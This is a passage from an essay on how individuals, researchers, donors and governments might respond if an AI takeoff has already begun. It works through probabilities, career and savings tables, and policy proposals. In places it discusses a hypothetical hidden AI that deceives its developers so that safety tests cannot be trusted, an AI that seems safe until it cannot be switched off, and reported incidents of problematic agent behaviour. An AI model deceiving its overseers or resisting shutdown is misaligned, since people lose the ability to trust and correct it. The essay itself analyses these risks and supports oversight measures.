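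In the example above, if a takeoff is equally likely to begin at any time in the next two years, the chance that one has begun reaches 10% in a little under six months. Without the 3% chance that one has already begun, it would take eight months. The plan would be much the same for either date. But if the chance that a takeoff has already begun is 10% or more, the date has passed, and a person who plans this way should be preparing for a takeoff in progress.

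The usual reply to this argument, that slow plans should change, is partly right. The table gives the chance that a project finishes before a takeoff begins, for three sets of beliefs.

| Length of project | 3% already, 30% within two years, 67% later or never | 30% already, 3% within two years, 67% later or never | 30% already, 30% within two years, 40% later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% | 69% | 63% |
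| 1 year | 82% | 69% | 55% |
| 2 years | 67% | 67% | 40% |

Swapping the 3% and the 30% has no effect on the two-year project, which would be too late in both cases. The swap matters most for the six-month project, which a person could probably finish if a takeoff were only coming soon. The two-year project becomes more likely to be too late only when the extra probability comes from "later or never", as in the last column. So before deciding whether a higher chance of "already" should change a plan, it helps to know which other possibility has become less likely.

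The researcher was also already working on AI safety, whereas most people have made no preparations and so have much more to change. The researcher did expect some news to matter, since having twice as much time might make more speculative research the better choice.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* argues that runaway self-improvement isn't close. In an introduction to it, the blogger Noah Smith says he is agnostic about that, but doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because he thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 whether or not it takes off in 2027. He may be right about where AI ends up, but the timing still matters, because thirteen years is long enough to train as a surgeon and practise for a while, or for a government to pass a law and fix its mistakes.

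Whether a takeoff has already begun or will begin soon matters least if it means a speedup in AI research, since a speedup that began six months ago calls for many of the same preparations as one that begins six months from now. The timing matters more if takeoff means a hidden AI, because a person who expects one next year can still trust today's safety tests, while a person who thinks one exists now can't. It matters most if takeoff means passing a point of no return, because efforts that work before that point mostly fail after it.

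### Getting on with ordinary life

C. S. Lewis made a well-known case for carrying on as usual in *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), an essay for readers frightened of nuclear war. He advised them to live as they would have in the sixteenth century, when plague visited London almost every year, or as they already did among cancer, air raids and car accidents. He argued that everyone was already going to die, and scientists had only added one more way for it to happen. If a bomb did come, people should be working, bathing the children or playing darts with friends when it fell. Bombs could break people's bodies, he wrote, but they "need not dominate our minds".

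This is good advice for anyone whose worry never leads to a decision. Someone who reads about AI takeoff for an hour every evening, but would do nothing differently whatever they read, might as well spend the hour on something they enjoy.

Lewis had more trouble with the objection that a nuclear war might end civilization as well as individual lives. He answered that the universe will eventually run down and end all life anyway. One recent reader replied that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner matters considerably. Lewis had already conceded part of this point, granting that even on a ship bound to sink some day, nobody would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now. Most passengers could do little about the boiler, but the engineer could lower the pressure. Like the engineer, some of the physicists who had worked on the bomb had a decision to make, and in the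 late 1940s they were campaigning for international control of atomic energy. They could do that without giving up ordinary pleasures such as an evening game of darts.

When someone urged readers who took AI risk seriously to spend more time thinking about it, a forum participant made a similar argument in response. The participant asked whether anyone would have told a farmer in the 1700s to stop working, learn engineering and think about what the industrial revolution would look like. The participant thought "wait and see" was also a good strategy.

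Even foreseeing the railways would have made little practical difference to most farmers during the industrial revolution, because the change took generations. But some people had real choices to make. A weaver in 1815 who was deciding whether a son should learn to weave by hand needed to know that power looms would ruin the trade within a few decades. For that, the weaver needed only some idea of what the new looms could do and how fast they were spreading, not a theory of the industrial revolution.

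Waiting is also safer when there will be time to respond to warning signs. In the same discussion, another reader thought a year would be long enough to react to an AI that was becoming dangerous. Someone asked what people would react to, since such an AI might seem safe and increasingly useful until nobody could turn it off.

The argument from ordinary life is strong for most people on most days, whichever version of the hypothesis is true. It is weakest for someone facing a choice that the research-speedup version would affect, such as whether to begin a long training course, and for anyone who could influence the takeoff itself.

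### Beliefs that nobody can test

Another objection is that a belief which predicts nothing can't guide action. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If a theory makes predictions about superintelligent AI but none about the systems that come before it, nobody can test it in time.

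Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives, because its developer trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could explain away anyone's behaviour like this. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. They say the same of the idea that today's AIs are all hiding hostile motives as part of a long-term plan.

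Yudkowsky had defended some untestable beliefs years earlier, in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. His example is a spaceship sent at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant cluster of galaxies. By the time it arrives, the universe will have expanded so much that the colonists can never send a message back, so nobody on Earth will ever find out what happened to them. Yet whether the ship is worth building depends on whether they will be alive and happy there, so a belief that nobody can check may still affect a decision.

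Yudkowsky doesn't accept every untestable belief, though. Well-tested laws of physics imply that the ship still exists after it is out of reach. Someone who believes without any reason that it will hit a speck of dust on the way has added an invisible event that no law implies. A hidden AI that never leaves any trace is like the speck of dust, because what people have learned about AI may show that one could exist but doesn't imply that one does.

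The dispute over the book continued an older one about whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested. In a forum debate, one participant argued that pessimists had made many testable predictions that differed from those of people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes. The participant said the pessimists had not distinguished themselves in this way from optimists who expected equally powerful AI but a better outcome, but neither had the optimists distinguished themselves from the pessimists. Another participant replied that a theory can be untestable regardless of what anyone else predicts, giving the example of "The sky could be green or not green", which fits every possible sky.

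The objection defeats the strictest version of the hidden-AI claim, under which every observation is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. It is less effective against looser versions than it was in 2025, because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some of the specific evidence that Barnett and colleagues asked for, though no evidence of a long-term plan.

The research-speedup version is easier to test, because people can measure how fast AI companies are improving their models. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes how critics attacked METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Some said the public report lacked rigour, and others said spending on computing power seemed to explain the growth. METR disagrees about computing power, but better data could settle this. The point-of-no-return version is harder to check in advance,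 although a government that tried to stop a training run would get some evidence.

### Policies that make sense either way

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a "normal technology". They think it could transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but gradually, as people find uses for it and change how they work. Much of what they recommend would be sensible even if they are wrong about the pace.

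*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends "resilience", which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. If companies that sell synthetic biological material screen their orders more carefully, a biological attack becomes harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. Better security for hospitals, schools and power grids also helps against hackers with or without AI. A government could do all of this without deciding whether a takeoff has begun.

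People who disagree about takeoff still support many of the same policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team jointly endorse independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and keeping today's AI systems from controlling anything critical. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that even the policies both camps support had led to no concrete federal action by May, so disagreement about takeoff can't be the only obstacle.

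The shared list is also useful against a hidden AI. Asterisk's essay advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Someone who suspected that a hostile AI was already hiding would want the same precautions.

The two camps disagree about stronger measures. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary steps such as stopping companies from selling some models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions gain little time and governments would have to keep tightening them. Their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, said that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned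 out to be a normal technology.

The value of a few months' delay depends on whether a takeoff has begun. If AI is improving at a steady pace, a three-month delay gives hospitals three more months to fix their software. If each generation of AI is speeding up work on the next, the same delay might come just before people lose the ability to supervise the process, which would make it far more valuable. A government can therefore adopt the shared list without a view on whether a takeoff has begun, but it needs one to decide on restrictions.

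Narayanan himself makes an exception for this case. In September 2026, he denied that Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is led by AI implied an intelligence explosion. He said that AI already wrote nearly all the code at many software companies, and they still needed engineers. In his view, people do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which slows things down but also keeps them in control. But he added that "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement in a closed loop without people, could end that control. He considered regulating it more important and more practical than limiting computing power.

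The *AI 2027* team expects that loop. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that it will begin within two to ten years, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do will then be irrelevant. The joint essay already conceded that their framework would fail if AI that can do almost everything people can came into use within a decade. So both sides agree that policy should be different if AI research runs without people, but they disagree about whether that will happen soon.

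Narayanan thinks the question matters for individuals even now. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July that the practical consequences of the two views are "very, very different". Someone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years might try to get rich before their skills lose their value. Someone who expects AI to amplify what people can do should spend those years building skills. A person who chooses money and turns out to be wrong about AI may have missed the best time in history to learn.

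### How speed changes safety work

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the kind of takeoff someone expects should affect their most basic ideas about their job.

In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022. People who already worry about it will do most of the research on making AI safe, so they should try to solve it as they would any other technical problem. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems misbehave in damaging ways first, and companies put many people to work on the causes. Researchers who are worried early should then work on what they expect those people to overlook.

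Shlegeris gave the example of using existing AI systems to help judge the answers of new ones. Safety researchers had proposed this, but developers who used AI every day would obviously try a simple version without being told to. The useful question was whether they would push the method to its limits. For years, Shlegeris had misunderstood some colleagues by picturing a fast takeoff while they pictured a slow one, and this continued even after Shlegeris had mostly come to agree with them.

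Another researcher doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger much clearer. Companies want products that seem to work, so they train their systems in ways that hide problems as well as fix them. If so, the risk might be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, and researchers couldn't count on industry to deal with it.

A takeoff that had already begun would be fast by Christiano's definition, so Shlegeris's argument would suggest that worried researchers have to solve the central problems themselves. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents caused the kind of visible trouble Shlegeris expected in a slow takeoff, and the company responded by watching them more closely. A researcher choosing a project now would learn more by finding out which problems AI companies are neglecting than by deciding whether to call the takeoff fast or slow.

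## What should a person do if it were true?

If a takeoff is already underway, how a person should respond depends mainly on what they can affect. Everyone has some control over their household, many people can still choose or change a career, and a few can influence what AI companies and governments do.

### People with no role in AI

Most of the steps in this table come from two guides posted on an internet forum in 2026, one about everyday life and one about careers. The everyday guide says AGI is likely within a decade, while the careers guide offers a way to plan without knowing when it will arrive. Neither claims that a takeoff has already begun, but nearly the same preparations would make sense if one had.

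| Step | Version that supports it | Cost if no takeoff has begun | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a password manager and a physical security key | Research speedup, hidden AI | An afternoon and the price of the key | Yes |
| Copy irreplaceable files to a drive kept offline | Research speedup, hidden AI | A drive and an hour or two a year | Yes |
| Keep 6 to 12 months of living costs in cash | Research speedup | Lower returns than shares usually give | Yes |
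| Give up dangerous habits | Research speedup, weakly | Some fun | Yes |
| Spend more time with old relatives and friends | All three | Time, and perhaps some income | Not the time, but few people regret it |
| Write to an elected representative | Research speedup; point of no return, if some influence is left | An hour | Yes |

Better passwords are worth having mainly because ordinary criminals get better tools as AI research speeds up. A hidden AI working outside its developer's computers would also need money and computing power, and could steal both, but a password would barely slow down an AI that can already deceive its own developer. The careers guide also suggests checking any urgent request for money through a second channel, such as a phone number you already have.

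The everyday guide argues that staying healthy matters more if AI leads to medicine that greatly extends life. A 35-year-old who rides a motorcycle would then be risking far more than the 45 or so years they would otherwise expect to live. Accidents, suicide and homicide cause about 58% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44. The guide therefore recommends not driving drunk or tired, avoiding hard drugs and looking after one's mental health, which is good advice even if the medicine never arrives.

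The writer's advice that women shouldn't rush to have children is risky because it depends on a forecast that, by the 2030s, fertility treatment will make pregnancy in one's forties about as routine as it is in one's thirties today. If treatment doesn't improve that much, a woman who waited until 42 can't regain the fertility she had at 35. The writer also tells patients to hear a doctor's "never" as "not for 5 to 20 years". This advice is safer because the writer concludes from it that patients should stay alive and avoid risky attempts at a cure today.

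### Saving or spending

The everyday guide first advises readers to take the family trip to Italy. If AGI goes well, people will be so much richer in 2040 that the money saved by skipping the trip will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The writer thinks people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar now than after 2050.

One commenter thought it might be better to invest money now and spend it later. If $1,000 invested today became $1,000,000 by 2040, when there would be better things to buy, it would make sense to wait. The shares people own when growth takes off might even determine how much of the resources in space they eventually control.

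The writer replied that this outcome requires a particular concentration of power. Shareholders would need enough power to shut out billions of people, but the richest shareholders would have to be unable or unwilling to dispossess the small ones. The writer also doubted that cancelling one holiday, and so having $107,500 instead of $100,000 at that point, would make any measurable difference. Another commenter noted that most readers won't have time to save enough to live on permanently, but that savings would still help them hold out for longer. This matters most in countries without large AI companies to tax, where any basic income might be low.

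The writer and the careers guide both support an emergency fund. The guide recommends one because hiring in a person's field could dry up for months. They disagree mainly about money for old age.

A 30-year-old who spends $7,500 on a trip would have about $41,000 less in retirement savings at 65, if investments grow 5% a year after inflation. Many people would accept that for a holiday with parents who may not be able to travel much longer. Giving up pension contributions is a bigger risk, because someone who skips $5,000 a year for five years from age 30 would have about $119,000 less at 65. Even with a 40% chance that the pension ends up worthless, contributing that $25,000 has an expected value of about $72,000 at 65, before any employer contributions. A person who thinks a takeoff has probably begun could reasonably save less for old age, but few people should stop saving entirely.

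### Using AI without depending on it

In a May 2026 lecture at Oxford, which he published in *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked, "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" He answered that people can "explore the future" by working out what they want to do with AI as it improves, or "retreat from the present" by dismissing it. Those who retreat will have to react to events, as societies did when they responded too late to Covid-19.

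Clark's main example is his newsletter about AI research, which he has written for almost ten years. He had an AI system search the archive for data and graph it, then asked for twenty more graphs. It read a few hundred papers and returned graphs based on some research he had never seen. The work took minutes instead of the weeks he would have needed.

The careers guide also tells people to use AI heavily, but warns that they can lose skills or never acquire them. It cites a study in which doctors who routinely used AI during endoscopies did worse once they no longer had it. The guide recommends attempting a task first, at least roughly, then asking the AI and studying the differences.

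Clark's story supports this warning. He could judge the new graphs because he had spent years making them by hand, and a beginner who started with the AI would not have that experience. For most people, a sensible approach is to try AI on something they already know well, so they can spot its mistakes. This requires a subscription and a few evenings, is easy to stop, and is useful whether or not AI is speeding up AI research.

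I think Clark's choice between exploring and retreating leaves out too much. A person can take AI seriously and still decide to use little of it, or campaign to slow it down. Clark says a slowdown would probably be good if countries and companies could coordinate one, but he treats the race as something people have to live with. His company also benefits when people embrace AI, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to look for advice elsewhere too.

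### Choosing a career

Someone choosing a career should give more weight to work that brings benefits soon. The careers guide recommends short qualifications, jobs that leave other options open, and defining oneself by a problem rather than a method. An analyst who sees the job as managing risk can change tools more easily than one who sees it as building spreadsheets. The writer acknowledges that moving up to more senior work may only help for a while, because AI may automate that work too.

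Sources give conflicting advice about whether to work on AI itself. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version of Christiano's November lectures, urges anyone who can to find a full-time job that helps with the risks. The careers guide criticizes advice to join a leading AI company as useful only to a tiny elite. Wiblin accepts that most people can't work on the risks full-time, and asks them to speak publicly about the problem instead.

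A 30-year-old might have to choose between taking a job now and starting a five-year degree. All the payoffs below are assumptions, measured in years of pay at that job.

The degree costs five years of pay plus fees worth another three, for a total of eight years' pay. It then raises earnings by 0.4 of a year's pay annually from age 35 to 65, which adds up to 12 years' pay. So if no takeoff disrupts the person's career, the degree leaves them four years' pay ahead of someone who took the job. If a takeoff has begun, we assume the degree is worthless by the time they finish it, which leaves them eight years' pay behind.

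The person could also take a one-year evening course while working. It costs 1 and raises pay by 0.1 a year for 34 years, for a net gain of 2.4. If a takeoff has begun, they lose 1. They could instead work for two years and start the degree only if it is clear by then that no takeoff has begun. Starting later leaves 28 years of higher pay instead of 30, so the degree would be worth 3.2.

The table gives the expected gain compared with taking the job and never studying, at three probabilities that a takeoff has begun.

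| Choice | 2% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the degree now | +3.8 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| Take the evening course | +2.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Work for two years, then decide | +3.1 | +2.9 | +1.9 |

At 2%, the person should start the degree. At 10%, starting now and waiting are almost equally good. At 40%, the degree is worse than the job, and waiting is best. The figures for waiting are too high, though, because it probably won't be clear after two years whether a takeoff has begun. If the person expects to learn little in that time, the evening course is the better choice at 40%.

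The degree looks worse if a takeoff might begin later. The person needs 20 years of higher pay to recover the cost of 8, so they break even only at 55. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a takeoff has already begun, a 50% chance that one will end the extra pay when the person is 45, and a 48% chance that neither happens. The expected gain from the degree is then −0.2. A cheaper or shorter degree, or one that raises pay more, would be much less sensitive to the chance of a later takeoff.

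A takeoff could also end the job. If the job lasted only two years, the student would give up two years of pay instead of five, and would lose 5 instead of 8. At 40%, the degree would then be slightly better than the job, although the evening course would still be better than both. The possibility that AI will take jobs is therefore a weaker reason to avoid studying than it seems.

Only the research-speedup version matters for this choice, because a hidden AI that does nothing for twenty years wouldn't affect the value of a degree. The person can also undo part of the decision by leaving after the first year, and would then lose about 1.6 instead of 8, so it's worth choosing a course that gives credit for each completed year.

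### Researchers, donors and officials

If months matter more than years, people who already work on AI risk have to decide what to do first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the objection that these people should work only on making AI safe, because a safe superintelligence could solve everything else. They agree that some work can wait. For instance, someone who searches for new drugs by hand will soon fall behind if AI becomes much better at it.

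But some problems may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and a later, more capable AI would then belong to that group. Other work takes time that AI can't easily shorten. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, politicians serve fixed terms, and the people in charge need time to learn enough to make good decisions.

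Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything after a race to superintelligence. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, and so might a rival in the same position. The winner of the race would have little reason to share. If a takeoff has begun, people should negotiate such agreements immediately and leave to AI the research it will soon do better.

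A donor faces a similar choice. Suppose a donation spread over five years would pay for 100 units of useful work, but spending it all this year would pay for only 90, because hurried hiring is wasteful. If a takeoff has begun and work done after two years comes too late, the slow plan produces only 40 useful units. The fast plan is better if the chance of that scenario is above about 17%. At 2% or 10%, the donor should spread the money out, and at 40% spend it now. The donor can't recover money already spent, so a donor whose probability is close to 17% might spend part of the donation early and keep the rest.

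Officials can take two inexpensive, easily reversed steps to prepare without deciding whether a takeoff has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that people agree beforehand on a clear "trigger point" that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, each advance might seem too small to justify a response. They also note that British and American civil servants who handle sensitive work often can't use the best AI models, and recommend changing the rules and training staff before a crisis.

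### What experts want institutions to do

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the most detailed set of proposals for governments. According to *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* (Stan, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, so their companies are not committed to the proposals.

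*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments first find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, what their AI systems have done wrong, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. Researchers need the spending figures to estimate whether AI progress can keep speeding itself up. Current rules either don't cover AI used only inside companies or don't specify which figures companies should report.

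Press reports show why compulsory reporting could help. Olson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies, but the public learned about the investigations from a news outlet.

Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies. They compare this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. An on-site auditor can ask why a team changed its plans or who checked an AI's work, details that may be missing from a written report.

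The paper also recommends that governments develop ways to steer automated AI research and limit its pace. A government could require safety measures before a company continues, cap how much a model's abilities may increase in a set period, or arrange with data centers to pause particular work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. They also want countries to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. The paper's remaining priority is to prepare society for the effects, with measures such as emergency plans and funding for medical defences against diseases designed with AI.

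Christiano wants to go further, and TheZvi summarises his position as a call to pause improvements to the most advanced AI methods until security and alignment are good enough to continue. Christiano worries that if companies wait until the middle of a rapid takeoff to try to slow down, somebody could steal the new models or the methods for building them. He also doesn't expect technical limits to provide a pause. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years.

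The table compares these proposals in the same way as the household steps.

| Measure | Version it helps with most | Cost if no takeoff has begun | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Research speedup | Staff time, some risk to trade secrets | Yes |
| Auditors inside companies | Research speedup, hidden AI | Salaries, more risk to trade secrets | Yes |
| Testing on isolated computers | Hidden AI | Slower tests | Yes |
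| A legal power to limit the pace | Point of no return, if some influence is left | Little until a government uses or abuses it | Yes, though governments seldom give up powers |
| A pause now | Research speedup, hidden AI | Later medicines and other benefits | The pause can end, but people can't recover the lost time |

The main argument against acting quickly is that governments might write bad rules. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Dean Ball wrote that the public was relying mostly on faith in AI companies. He still opposed mandatory standards then because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. This objection applies more to detailed technical rules than to reports, which would give policymakers some of the knowledge Ball thought they lacked.

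In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a middle position. They warn that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases, so they recommend steps that will have little downside if the danger turns out to be exaggerated but will make it possible to slow down if the danger is real. I find this the most convincing approach for anyone whose probability is around 10%. Someone at 40% has a much stronger case for a pause, provided other companies and countries would join it.

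### What an ordinary citizen can support

Private citizens can't inspect AI companies or negotiate with China, but they can support every measure in the table. Rodriguez argues that the eventual rules will depend on what voters understand and ask for. One AI safety researcher thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow the most advanced AI development. If so, public pressure only has to change the minds of those few people.

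A specific request is more useful than general alarm. An American could ask a member of Congress whether they support making AI companies report how much of their research AI does. They could also ask about the SAFE AI Act, the draft bill that would let an agency limit how fast models gain abilities. In many countries, people can also comment on proposed regulations, donate to groups that work on these issues full-time, or ask candidates for their views before an election.

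Supporters of a pause can join a lawful protest. Shapira's interview with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse advertised a march in London on November 21, organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They also discussed building a "speed dial" for AI instead of a pause button, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues propose. A citizen who finds a complete pause too drastic can campaign for the ability to slow AI down.

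Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Many people who would refuse to give up a useful tool might accept a slowdown that made them wait longer for the next one.

### How the response goes wrong

People can harm themselves by treating a takeoff as an emergency that will end next week. A forum essay from 2022 concluded that what people should change in an emergency depends partly on how long it will last. Skipping sleep makes sense for a few hours while a house is on fire, but not for five years.

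Suppose a researcher goes from 40 hours a week to 60 and burns out after nine months, then can't work for a year. If every hour is equally productive, those nine months produce 13.5 months of ordinary work. A colleague who keeps working 40 hours catches up four and a half months after the burnout. So the extra hours are worthwhile only if the work that matters ends within about 13 months, and even then only if a tired researcher makes no more mistakes than a rested one.

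Panic also makes bad decisions feel urgent. Someone who has just read a frightening forecast could wait a week before resigning, selling a house or cashing in a pension. Even if a takeoff has begun, a week's delay will seldom matter to one household, and it leaves time to ask a friend who doesn't follow AI whether the plan makes sense.

No version of the hypothesis justifies violence, threats or sabotage. These acts do people irreversible harm whether or not a takeoff has begun. Even if one has begun, they would be unlikely to help, since several companies in more than one country are building similar systems. An attack on one company would give its rivals an advantage and make peaceful critics of AI easier to dismiss. The hidden-AI version is especially dangerous, because a person who treats missing evidence as proof of concealment can justify almost anything to themselves. Someone who begins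 to think this way should talk to a person they trust, and get professional help if the thoughts persist.

The last common mistake is a plan that works only if disaster happens when predicted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. In *AI #194*, he tells readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

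He also expects critics to say that a quiet 2027 discredits everyone who thought the year might be dramatic. A quiet year should lower people's estimates of the chance that AI will transform the world, but often by less than the critics will claim. If someone gives a 30% chance that this happens in 2027, 50% that it happens later and 20% that it never does, a quiet 2027 lowers their chance that it ever happens from 80% to 71% (50/70). It counts much more against the forecast of someone who was nearly certain about 2027.

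A forum post from 2025 suggested that people who focus on AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider if the situation feels much the same in 2028. That is good advice for habits as well as beliefs. A person may still think a takeoff is likely but decide that three years of constant worry have achieved nothing.

Choosing a review date also makes it easier to return to an ordinary plan. The 30-year-old who put off the degree could decide now to reconsider in two years, and write down what would count as a reason to apply. If nothing has happened by then, waiting will have cost them 0.8 of a year's pay.
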